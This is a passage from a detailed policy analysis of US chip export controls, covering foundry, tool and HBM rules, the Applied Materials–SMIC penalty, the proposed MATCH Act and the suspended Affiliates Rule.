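TSMC paused several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers after the rule appeared, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the rule would delay chips for phones and self-driving cars and hurt startups in many Asian countries. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC has not confirmed the pause and that nobody has said how many shipments it affects. Some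 of the delay may last only until TSMC has sorted its customers into the new categories.

### Security gains and the burden on designers

The rule addresses what went wrong in the Sophgo case. Because Sophgo is a Chinese company, it could not have been approved or authorized, so TSMC would have had to presume that Sophgo's dies were controlled, however Sophgo described them. TSMC would have needed a license if Sophgo had wanted the dies unpackaged or had sent them to a packager it chose. Huawei would now need a front company that can pass a government review, or one in a partner country that can pass the foundry's screening.

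The second of these is still possible, because until December 31 a front company with a Canadian headquarters and a well-hidden owner can be authorized without any decision by BIS, and the foundry may then accept its data sheet. The quarterly reports would give BIS a chance to notice unusual orders, but possibly only after the foundry had shipped thousands of chips. The requirement to apply for approval narrows this gap, though BIS will have to review the applications quickly and carefully. In April it expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and add 20 approved designers, but that was before the November rule gave designers in Israel and Singapore a much stronger reason to apply.

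The January 2025 version put a fairly light burden on honest companies. Designers in Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries, who BIS said account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, could keep ordering chips if they provided some information. Designers elsewhere could still order phone and car chips if the transistor count was low enough.

The case for denying some designers that last option is weaker. A transistor count from TSMC or an approved OSAT does not depend on the customer's honesty, so a customer gains nothing by giving a false name. A chip with 3 billion transistors is not a useful substitute for an H100, whoever designed it. BIS could audit OSATs if it doubts that every attestation is accurate, and require reports if it wants to know more about designers in these countries before they grow. A lower limit for these designers, perhaps 15 billion transistors, would also free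 most of their ordinary chips and still be far below the transistor counts of the processors BIS is worried about.

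## Controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory

A Chinese chip designer that can't use a foreign foundry can turn to a factory, or fab, in China. The fab needs machines that come mostly from five companies: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. An AI processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it.

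BIS restricts chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory even when the buyer is not on a restricted-party list. A tool can need a license because of its specifications, and a memory stack can need one because of its bandwidth relative to its size. Even an ordinary spare part can need a license because of the fab that will use it.

### Tools that need a license for China

ECCN 3B001 covers machines that make chips, and 3B002 covers machines that test and inspect them. In October 2022, BIS put certain essential tools in a new code, 3B090. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) moved them to 3B001 and 3B002, added more tools, and required a license to send any of them to Macau or a D:5 country.

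Each paragraph of 3B001 describes a kind of machine by what it can do. A lithography scanner, for example, projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. A scanner that uses 193-nanometer deep ultraviolet (DUV) light is in 3B001 if it can print features of 45 nanometers or smaller and align one layer with the next to within 1.50 nanometers. Scanners that can align layers to within 2.4 nanometers, but not to within 1.50, are in a newer code, 3B993.

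The license requirement for these 3B001 tools applies whatever the buyer plans to make. A supplier needs a license to send a 3B001 scanner to a Shanghai fab that would use it to make washing machine chips, because the same scanner could help make AI chips. Many older and simpler tools are in 3B991, and suppliers can send those to most Chinese buyers without a license unless an end-use or named-party rule applies.

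### The advanced-node test

Section 744.23 of the EAR, which also contains the headquarters rule, can require a license for items that BIS doesn't otherwise restrict. It applies to any item subject to the EAR if the supplier knows that a fab in Macau or a D:5 country will use the item to develop or produce chips, and that the fab makes "advanced-node" chips. A fab meets that last condition if it makes any chip in this table.

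| Type of chip | Advanced-node if it has |
|---|---|
| Logic, such as processors | Non-planar transistors, or a production node of 16/14 nanometers or less |
| NAND, the memory in solid-state drives | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM, a processor's working memory | A memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometers, more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

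BIS has changed the DRAM test twice. Until December 2024, the test used a limit of 18 nanometers for half-pitch, a measure of how closely a maker packs the lines on a chip. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), fabs could greatly increase memory density without crossing that limit by designing more compact cells or stacking them. The old test also did not cover HBM. BIS replaced it with limits of 0.0019 square micrometers for cell area and 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter for memory density.

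Those limits lasted about six weeks. The January 2025 foundry rule lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter. A 16-gigabit chip from CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, exceeds that limit but not the December one. TechInsights, the firm that found the TSMC die in Huawei's processor, measured the chip at about 67 square millimeters, which gives a density of 0.24. The rule also added a criterion based on the number of through-silicon vias, the vertical connections drilled through a die so that it can be stacked in HBM.

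The test depends on what a fab makes, regardless of who owns it, so it also covers the advanced memory fabs that the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. BIS used to let those fabs receive American tools under standing approvals. It ended those approvals on December 31, 2025, and gave the two companies permission for 2026 only.

### One hose and two fabs

Suppose a company in Ohio makes a cooling hose that fits many kinds of industrial machine. The hose is EAR99, so the company can send it to most Chinese factories without a license. Two Chinese fabs, neither on a US list, each order 50 hoses. The fab in Wuxi makes 28-nanometer chips with planar transistors for cars, and the fab in Shanghai makes 14-nanometer processors.

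The Wuxi order needs no license, but the Shanghai order does if the supplier knows what the fab makes, even though a hose doesn't affect how small a transistor the fab can print. BIS covers such trivial items because a fab can't run without thousands of them. If the Wuxi fab converts a line to 14 nanometers next year, its next order will need a license too, so the supplier has to keep its information about the fab current.

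The Shanghai fab can try to buy a similar hose from a German company. If the German hose has no American content or other link that brings it under the EAR, section 744.23 doesn't apply to it. This limits what the end-use rule can achieve alone and is the main complaint of American suppliers.

### When the supplier can't tell which fab will use the part

Now suppose one Chinese company owns both fabs and orders 100 hoses for a central warehouse. The Ohio company doesn't know where each hose will go, but under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable. The buyer's advanced fab is an obvious warning sign. Before shipping, the Ohio company needs to find out which building will use the hoses and what chips that building makes.

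The rule is stricter for equipment, materials, software and technology in Category 3 of the Commerce Control List, which covers electronics. As with the semiconductor software in the slides for ESD Alliance, a supplier needs a license if it knows that such an item is for chip production at a Chinese fab but doesn't know whether the fab makes advanced-node chips. A supplier of hoses may ship if it has checked and found no sign of an advanced fab, but a supplier of 3B991 parts must either establish that the fab doesn't make advanced-node chips or apply for a license.

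In December 2024, BIS published eight new red flags, several of which help with this question:

- A fab that says it makes older chips orders a tool designed for advanced ones.
- A distributor with no factory orders a tool that the supplier normally customizes for the user or installs itself.
- A customer wants service for a tool that someone has altered for more advanced work since its export.
- A new customer shares managers or leading engineers with a company on the Entity List, or wants a part that the supplier designed for such a company.
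- The fab's building physically connects to another building where advanced-node production takes place.

BIS normally treats each building as a separate facility. But if an enclosed bridge carries wafers between a 28-nanometer building and a 14-nanometer building, the supplier must treat both as advanced unless it can show otherwise. This could change the result for the Wuxi fab. BIS tells suppliers to resolve any doubt by requesting an advisory opinion, but that could take longer than the fab is willing to wait for a part such as a hose.

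Section 744.23 also restricts supplies to Chinese companies that build chipmaking tools. A supplier needs a license for any item on the Commerce Control List, but not for EAR99 items, if it knows that such a company will use the item to develop or produce specified tools. BIS clarified in December 2024 that this includes an item that another manufacturer first builds into a foreign-made component. An American company that sells listed control chips to a Malaysian circuit-board maker may therefore need a license if it knows the boards are for a toolmaker in Beijing.

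### High-bandwidth memory

ECCN 3A090.c covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The supplier calculates this by dividing the stack's bandwidth by its area or, if the stack is inside a package, the package's bandwidth by the package's area. The figures below use typical specifications.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | In 3A090.c? |
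|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 graphics memory chip | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | No |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Yes |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 110 | 7.4 | Yes |

The limit separates HBM from ordinary memory by a wide margin, and BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. BIS chose to limit bandwidth density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let a chip designer use more stacks of a smaller size at little extra cost.

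A supplier needs a license to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, or to a firm from one of those places that is located elsewhere. The advanced computing foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to HBM from South Korean factories, which matters because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply. When BIS reviews license applications, it presumes approval for shipments to a foreign company's site in China and denial for shipments to Chinese companies.

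3A090.c does not cover HBM packaged with an AI processor, such as the H20's memory, but it still covers a stack on a die that only controls the memory.

License Exception HBM helps American and allied companies that package their chips in China. It covers stacks with a density below 3.3, such as the HBM2 in the table. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, an American or allied company must own and operate the packaging site, and the exporter must account for the stacks it sends and gets back. BIS also has a temporary general license for HBM and some tool parts that companies send to China in supply chains for products used elsewhere. This license ends in December 2026 under the December 2024 rule, unless BIS extends it.

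BIS introduced the HBM control because Chinese AI chips depended on imported memory. A Chinese fab that can make a good processor still needs HBM to produce a competitive AI chip. The control restricts purchases of HBM, and the DRAM test complements it by restricting the supplies that CXMT would need to make HBM.

### The December 2024 foreign direct product rules

BIS found that Chinese companies were still buying tools made outside the United States with US technology, so in December 2024 it added two foreign direct product rules. One covers specified advanced tools for any buyer in a D:5 country or Macau. The other covers a wider range of tools for companies whose Entity List entry carries "footnote 5", which marks firms that BIS connects with advanced chip production.

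| | Country-wide rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be involved? | Any buyer in Macau or a D:5 country | A footnote 5 company, as a party or as the buyer of equipment that will contain the item |
| Which items? | Specified tools in 3B001 and 3B002 | Many other chipmaking tools and parts, including those in 3B991 and 3B993 |
| Does the supplier need knowledge? | Yes, of the destination | Yes, of the company's role |

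Both rules can apply because of a single chip inside a tool. Suppose a South Korean company builds an etching machine with its own technology and no American parts, but the controller chip comes from a Taiwanese fab that uses American machines. That chip is enough to bring the etching machine under the EAR if the other conditions are met. Almost all modern machines contain chips, and BIS presumes that every chip comes from a fab with at least one qualifying American tool. A supplier therefore has to treat any listed machine with a chip in it as covered until it can show otherwise.

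Suppliers in 33 countries are largely exempt: Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and all of the European Union except Cyprus and Malta. BIS reasoned that these governments belong to international export control groups and can control the important tools themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list. Under the country-wide rule, the exemption depends on where the supplier ships from, and firms from restricted countries cannot use it. A supplier in an unlisted country is also exempt if that country's government has adopted equivalent controls.

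The footnote 5 exemptions depend on where a supplier ships from and where it is headquartered. A supplier in South Korea needs a US license only for 3B993 tools, and only if South Korea has no equivalent control. A Taiwanese company shipping from Taiwan needs a license for the whole range of covered tools. A Dutch company shipping from Taiwan needs one only for 3B993 tools, because its headquarters are in an exempt country. The United States isn't on the exempt list, so an American toolmaker's factory in Malaysia faces the full requirement.

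License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility lets suppliers send less sensitive equipment to listed fabs that make only older chips. It requires 45 days' advance notice, a report on each installation, and a yearly confirmation that the fab isn't using the equipment for advanced-node chips. BIS initially made one company eligible.

### American engineers and companies in Chinese fabs

Chipmaking tools need regular maintenance, and a fab may need the maker's engineers as much as the tools. The EAR therefore restricts goods and, under section 744.6, the activities of US persons. US persons include US citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the United States.

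US persons need a license to supply or service foreign-made items outside the EAR if they know the items are for an advanced-node fab in Macau or a D:5 country. They also need one for certain advanced tools anywhere in those places, whatever the fab makes. In December 2024 BIS matched its list of these tools to the one in its country-wide license requirement. US persons also need a license to arrange such a deal, even if they never handle the goods.

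Since November 2023, BIS has exempted Americans from this rule's license requirement if they work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, as long as a restricted-country firm doesn't hold a majority of the company. An American engineer at ASML can repair a Dutch scanner in a Shanghai fab without a license under this rule. If she worked for the fab itself, she would need one for the same repair.

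The exemption doesn't cover American companies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA can't service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, while the Dutch and Japanese governments still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for tools they could no longer sell there.

### Applied Materials and SMIC

The largest penalty against a toolmaker came under a control on a named buyer. Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. It had long sold tools to SMIC, China's leading foundry, and shipped most of them without a license because they were classified as 3B991 or EAR99.

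On September 25, 2020, BIS sent Applied an "is informed" letter that required a license to send 3B991 items, among others, to SMIC. On December 18 it added SMIC to the Entity List, which extended the requirement to everything subject to the EAR. Applied had been preparing for restrictions since the spring with a plan it called "dual-build". Under the plan, workers in Gloucester, Massachusetts, would begin building an implanter, then ship the unfinished modules and nearly all the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea. Staff there would finish and test most of the modules before sending the equipment to SMIC. The day after the September letter, a manager told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

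BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 56 violations. Applied made 54 unlicensed shipments worth $118,450,150 between March 23, 2021, and June 3, 2022. It also attempted two more, worth about $3.9 million each, in November 2020 and July 2022.

Applied's trade specialists believed that the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product, which could stay outside the EAR under the de minimis rule. That test comes from customs law, and the EAR do not use it. The specialists put the test into a checklist, gave great weight to the hours of labor in South Korea, and overrode an automatic block on SMIC shipments whenever an order met the checklist. BIS concluded that the equipment was of US origin, because production began in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts came from there. The de minimis rule did not apply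 because it covers only foreign-made items.

In February 2026 Applied agreed to pay $252,500,300, twice the value of the goods. BIS (2026) called this the statutory maximum and said that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer worked for the company. Applied must also complete two audits of its exports to China. If it fails to pay or to complete the audits, BIS can activate a suspended three-year export ban. Applied Materials' Korean-language statement, *어플라이드 머티어리얼즈, 미 상무부와 합의 도달* (2026), attributes the shipments to a misunderstanding of the rules and adds that the Justice Department and the securities regulator closed their inquiries without action.

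The misunderstanding was probably real, since Applied sought more than 100 licenses for SMIC in the same period, which would have drawn attention to any deliberate scheme. But a company that rebuilds its production process around one restricted customer has a strong reason to ask BIS first whether the plan is allowed. Applied was under pressure because it estimated internally that it could lose more than $1 billion a year if SMIC moved to foreign suppliers.

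In 2021, shipping these implanters to SMIC required a license only because of the letter and the listing; their classification did not require one. Today, even if SMIC were on no list, the advanced-node test would require a license for shipments to its 14-nanometer and 7-nanometer fabs, but not to a separate building that makes only older chips.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is close to replacing part of this system with country-wide controls that allied toolmakers would also have to follow. Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) announced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on April 2. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate version.

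The first of the bill's two main restrictions prohibits sales of the most essential "chokepoint" tools to any destination in China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that these include immersion DUV scanners, which print finer features by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and that an amendment removed a blanket ban on tools that etch at very low temperatures. According to Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), the prohibition exempts fabs in China that American or allied companies control.

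The second restriction covers every fab of five Chinese companies: the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and Huawei. A supplier to these companies would no longer have to find out which building makes which chips. A SMIC fab that makes 28-nanometer car chips would face the same restrictions as one that makes AI processors.

A March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give US agencies 60 days to list the covered tools and fabs, and would require the agencies to begin talks with allied governments immediately. If those governments did not adopt matching controls within 150 days, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. According to The Next Web, an expanded foreign direct product rule would cover equipment containing any American technology, wherever it was made. The 33-country exemption would then protect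 ASML and Tokyo Electron much less.

The original bill would also have banned allied companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators softened the ban to a requirement for US permission. That is closer to the position of American toolmakers, who can also apply for a license.

In July, congressional leaders took steps to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to this year's defense bill. In early December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed, agreed to include all three. The defense bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

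BIS has done less on tools than on chips and data centers. ChinaTalk, writing after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, found no substantive update to the tool controls since December 2024. The administration's AI Action Plan calls for controls on the subsystems inside chipmaking tools, according to the slides for ESD Alliance. The MATCH Act would, among other things, write existing controls into statute, so that a later administration couldn't relax them without Congress.

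### The case for country-wide controls

Supporters argue that controls on particular companies and fabs are too easy to avoid. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says that China gets around them through front companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes a related worry that companies buy tools for older fabs and then move them to advanced ones. A supplier can check the destination fab when it ships a tool but has no reliable way to check where the tool is years later.

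Supporters of the MATCH Act also want to remove the disadvantage American companies face. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that if one supplier leaves the Chinese market and another takes its place, the controls are only as strong as the most permissive country's. Even if allies adopt similar rules later, Chinese fabs can stockpile tools in the meantime. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* also presents the bill as a way to close gaps in controls on servicing and on individual companies.

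China's purchases support the point about stockpiling. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on China found that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, after about two years of controls. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and almost 39 percent of the companies' combined sales. Much of the equipment was legal to sell and went to fabs that make older chips, so the total doesn't measure how much advanced capacity China gained.

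### Objections from toolmakers and allied governments

SEMI, the trade association for the chip equipment and materials industry, asks for "narrowly tailored, multilateral export controls". American toolmakers have good reason to emphasize "multilateral". According to Applied Materials' internal messages from 2021, foreign competitors were telling SMIC that they could deliver immediately. The MATCH Act would make controls more multilateral by threatening allies, but its ban would cover all of China, which is hard to call narrow.

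The Dutch government objects mainly to that threat. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government considers the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds that the government is concerned about sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. In November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If the bill passes, the government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the European Union.

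China provided about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent of its revenue to come from there in 2026. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that servicing and upgrading installed machines brought ASML 3.3 billion euros worldwide in the third quarter, more than 25 percent of its sales. If 20 percent of that also came from China, losing all Chinese service work would cost ASML about 660 million euros a quarter.

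Sjoerdsma also accused the United States of a double standard for asking allies to tighten controls on tools while licensing H200-class chips for China. The two policies can be consistent if the aim is to keep China buying finished American chips and unable to make its own. But that explanation won't reassure the Dutch government, because ASML would lose some of its Chinese customers while Nvidia kept its own.

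The Japanese government has been less outspoken. It has required licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, but it still lets Tokyo Electron service machines in Chinese fabs. Its policy is similar to the Dutch one, and the bill would give Japan the same 150-day deadline.

China could also respond. Its Commerce Ministry warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" if the bill became law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports further objections from Beijing in July. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that China has restricted critical minerals in the past, and warns that the bill could disrupt supplies of Chinese-made memory chips and speed up China's efforts to build its own tools.

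The case for controlling service is stronger than the case for banning sales to the whole country. Chinese fabs already have years of stockpiled machines, which a sales ban can't recover, but those machines become less useful without the maker's parts and engineers. Requiring permission for service would also let officials refuse it to a fab that makes AI processors while allowing it for one that makes car chips. The ban on immersion scanners does not distinguish between those fabs, so it does more harm to ordinary chip production. It also gives Chinese toolmakers a guaranteed market for any scanner they build.

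## The Affiliates Rule and the limits of named lists

The main alternative to thresholds is to make the lists of named buyers reach further. BIS tried this on September 29, 2025, with the Affiliates Rule. If listed parties own half or more of a foreign company, the rule automatically applies the same restrictions to that company. BIS suspended the rule after six weeks, but it will return in January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

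The rule applies to owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User (MEU) List and parts of the Treasury Department's sanctions list (BIS, Federal Register, 2025). The MEU List names foreign organizations that BIS considers military buyers. BIS took the 50 percent test from the Treasury, which has long used it for sanctions.

Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that without the rule, a listing covers only the listed company and parts of it that are not separate legal entities, such as branches. A separately incorporated subsidiary can buy for itself. If it acts as a front for its listed parent, General Prohibition 10 applies, but the seller has to notice that it is a front. Even a branch could fall outside a listing if it was in another country, as in BIS's example of a Malaysian sales office of a company listed in China. The Affiliates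 Rule was meant to cover such offices too, though ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* found that change only in the preamble and not in the regulatory text.

### Adding up ownership

If two companies on the Entity List own 30 percent and 20 percent of a pump maker in Vietnam, the rule covers the pump maker because their stakes add up to 50 percent. This is true even if the owners are unrelated and neither controls the business. According to Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), the result is the same if one owner is on the Entity List and the other is on the MEU List. If the stakes were 30 and 19 percent, the rule would not apply automatically.

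If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to the company they own. In BIS's example, a listed company owns 35 percent, and exports to it of anything subject to the EAR require a license, with a presumption of denial. Another listed company owns 15 percent, and exports to it require a license only for items on the Commerce Control List, with case-by-case review. The jointly owned company is subject to the first owner's terms, and would be even if the stakes were reversed. Footnotes that extend some listings to foreign-made goods, such as footnote 5, can also apply to the jointly owned company through a 15 percent shareholder.

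The rule also applies through chains of companies. Suppose a listed company owns 50 percent of company B, which owns 50 percent of company C. B takes on the restrictions because a listed company owns half of it, and C takes them on because B owns half of it. The rule doesn't multiply the stakes, so it covers C even though the listed company's economic share of C is only 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). If C owned half of a company D, the rule would cover D as well, with the listed company's share down to 12.5 percent.

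Conversely, the Treasury's method can leave a company unrestricted even when the listed company's economic share of it is above 50 percent. Suppose the listed company owns 49 percent of B and 40 percent of C, and B owns the other 60 percent of C. The listed company's economic share of C is 0.49 × 60 + 40, or 69.4 percent. But B's stake in C doesn't count, because the listed company owns less than 50 percent of B. That leaves only the listed company's direct 40 percent stake, so C is unrestricted. Davis Polk notes that BIS has not expressly adopted this part of the Treasury's method, but the firm expects BIS to follow a similar approach.

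Restrictions pass from a listed company to the companies it owns, but not to its parent. An unlisted holding company with one listed subsidiary can therefore set up a second subsidiary that the rule doesn't cover. For example, BIS listed Apex, the Alibaba company, with Megaspeed. With the rule in force, Apex's listing would cover any foreign company in which Apex owned at least half, but not Alibaba or its other subsidiaries. The rule also doesn't cover companies in the United States.

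### Minority stakes and unknown owners

A listed company can control a business without owning half of it. Suppose it holds 45 percent of a Turkish distributor and appoints three of the five directors, while hundreds of small investors hold the rest. The Affiliates Rule does not cover the distributor, because the rule counts only ownership. BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a red flag, so a seller has to check whether the goods are for the listed company. If the checks resolve that concern, the seller does not need a license under this rule. BIS warns that it may later list such companies by name.

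A seller may know that a listed company owns part of the distributor but be unable to find out how much. The Affiliates Rule added Red Flag 29 to BIS's guidance for this situation. The seller must determine the percentage. If it can't, it must get any license that a sale to the listed owner would need, or find a license exception that applies. The license application names the listed owner, describes the checks the seller made and explains why they failed. If BIS finds that listed parties own less than half, it returns the application because no license is needed.

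The rule carries strict liability, so a seller that ships without a license violates it if a listed company turns out to own half of the customer, even if the seller had no idea that company was involved. BIS says companies should match their checks to the risk. ArentFox Schiff points out that BIS has not said how much checking it expects when nothing looks wrong, or how it will decide a license application when neither BIS nor the seller can establish who owns the customer.

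### The suspension and the trade truce

The rule was in force for 42 days. After President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce in South Korea, BIS suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) describes the delay as one of the main US concessions. In return, according to National Law Review, China suspended the controls on rare earth minerals it had announced in October 2025.

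BIS did not mention the truce with China in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). It said only that it would keep evaluating the national security questions, and it provided for the rule's return in the same document. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* adds that the suspension covers the affiliates of all listed companies, wherever they are, so the truce also helped the Turkish subsidiaries of listed Russian companies.

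On September 23, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce. On November 9, the day before the Affiliates Rule was due to return, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rule's suspension to January 10, 2027, to match. BIS wrote "through" that day in its summary but "until" that day in the line that sets the legal dates, so a cautious seller would treat January 10 as the first day the rule applies again. Red Flag 29 is also suspended until then, but the general duty to resolve red flags still applies.

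BIS had announced no further change by early December. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that other parts of the truce, including tariff relief and China's pause on additional rare earth controls, also end on January 10. China's Commerce Ministry has said the November chip rule violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. On November 25, the US government announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China. But the two governments are still negotiating an extension, and Trump and Xi are likely to meet again in Miami in December, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

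National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool whatever happens in January. It advises exporters to identify their customers' owners now and to review orders due for delivery on or after January 10. The delay also helps listed companies, which will have had 14 months to sell their stakes in affiliates down to below 50 percent.

### Three tests on one company

Suppose a company in Mexico City assembles network equipment. Advanced AI chips don't need a license for Mexico based on location alone, so whether the seller needs one depends on the company. In the first version, BIS has put the company on the Entity List with an entry that covers everything subject to the EAR. In the second, the company is on no list, but a Turkish company with the same kind of entry owns half of it. In the third, neither the company nor any of its owners is on a list, but its ultimate parent is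 headquartered in Chengdu.

| Item subject to the EAR | Named on the Entity List | Half owned by a listed company | Parent headquartered in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100 chips | License | License once the Affiliates Rule returns | License |
| Older chipmaking tool (3B991) | License | License once the Affiliates Rule returns | No license |
| Office printer (EAR99) | License | License once the Affiliates Rule returns | No license |

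The headquarters rule applies to the server but not to the company's other purchases, while a listing can affect almost everything the company buys, even printer cartridges. But some Entity List entries cover only certain items, and the MEU List applies only to a specified set, so a company on that list could still buy a printer.

The headquarters rule also requires knowledge on the seller's part, while the other two tests do not.

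For AI chips, the Affiliates Rule adds fairly little to the controls on Chinese companies, because the headquarters rule already covers most of their foreign subsidiaries. It would help sellers with joint ventures. If a listed Beijing company and a Munich company each owned half of a data center in Poland, where location alone doesn't require a license, a seller would no longer have to decide whether the data center had a Chinese ultimate parent. The rule would matter more for ordinary goods, and for companies whose listed owners are outside the countries that the chip rules restrict.

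### The case for lists

BIS can add a company to the Entity List only if it has reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to believe that the company is involved in activities against US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides by majority vote. The company can ask the committee to remove it, but removal requires a unanimous vote. A Chinese animation studio that can't buy an H100 because of rules that don't name buyers has had no individual assessment and has no listing to appeal.

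Lists are also easy for sellers to use. The government combines its lists of restricted parties in the Consolidated Screening List, which a small exporter can check without knowing anything about chips. To apply a threshold, the exporter may need to know a processor's die area or whether an advertised speed includes sparsity.

Thresholds also catch many harmless buyers, as BIS has acknowledged by writing exclusions. In the November 2026 rule, BIS exempted recommender systems and excused American companies from the license requirement for the five countries. Israeli chip designers got no such relief. They are affected because of their location, although nobody has accused them as a group of supplying China.

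### The case against relying on lists

When BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, it made much of the argument against named lists itself. It said that listed companies could set up new foreign companies to deceive sellers, and that although it "frequently published additional final rules" to add those companies, there was a risk that more would appear. BIS runs the list, which gives its account some weight. But it was justifying a rule it wanted to adopt, and it described the risk without measuring how often companies evade controls this way.

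Ownership can change quickly. The research firm Kharon reports that on October 1, 2025, two days after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, a British businessman transferred a company he wholly owned to two close associates, who took half each. The transfer may have been a response to the rule, but he had been transferring other companies to one of the same associates since 2022. A seller who checked only the current shareholders would have missed his connection to the company.

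Listings can also be delayed for reasons unrelated to evidence, as Megaspeed's late listing suggests. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, that listing covers only the seven companies BIS named. A new Megaspeed subsidiary would not be on the list, but its suppliers would still need a license to send it AI chips in Singapore or Malaysia, because a threshold applies to a new company from its first day.

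### What widening the lists costs

The Affiliates Rule makes named lists harder to evade, but it weakens their main advantage, which is that sellers can simply look up a buyer's name. BIS acknowledges that the Consolidated Screening List would no longer be complete, because the rule also covers companies that are not on it. Sellers would have to research ownership, which is difficult when a buyer is private or based in a country with poor company records. BIS suggests that commercial screening services can help.

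BIS expects the rule to add only 245 license applications a year. Most of the burden would probably fall on sellers that research their customers' owners and find nothing wrong. A wider list also covers more harmless buyers. According to ArentFox Schiff, BIS will not treat hospitals differently if a listed organization owns them. A covered company can ask for an exclusion, but it needs the same unanimous vote as a company that wants to leave the list.

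Companies can get around both named lists and chip thresholds, but lists are easier to get around. A listed buyer can register a new company for a small fee and without outside help. Getting around a chip threshold usually takes a new or modified chip, such as Nvidia's H20, and only a few companies can design one. But once such a chip exists, any unlisted buyer in China can order it.

Thresholds therefore suit AI chips better, because a few products account for most of the computing power and BIS can describe them by their performance. They are of little use for ordinary goods such as printers and hoses, where only the buyer or the use can make a sale dangerous. BIS needs lists and end-use rules for those goods. The Affiliates Rule would strengthen the lists where they are weakest, so it is odd to trade it away for two months at a time.

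## One server order checked step by step

A company that sells AI servers has to apply several of these rules to the same order, and the customer has most of the information the seller needs. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025) lists 11 red flags, seven recommended checks, and the details that a customer's certificate should contain.

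### Red flags and recommended checks

Some of the red flags would look suspicious in any trade. The buyer may give only a home address for a large order, have almost no presence online, or share an address with a company on a US restricted-party list. The shipping papers may name a freight forwarder or mail center as the final recipient. Other red flags are specific to AI chips, such as a data center that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers, or a cloud company that can't confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China.

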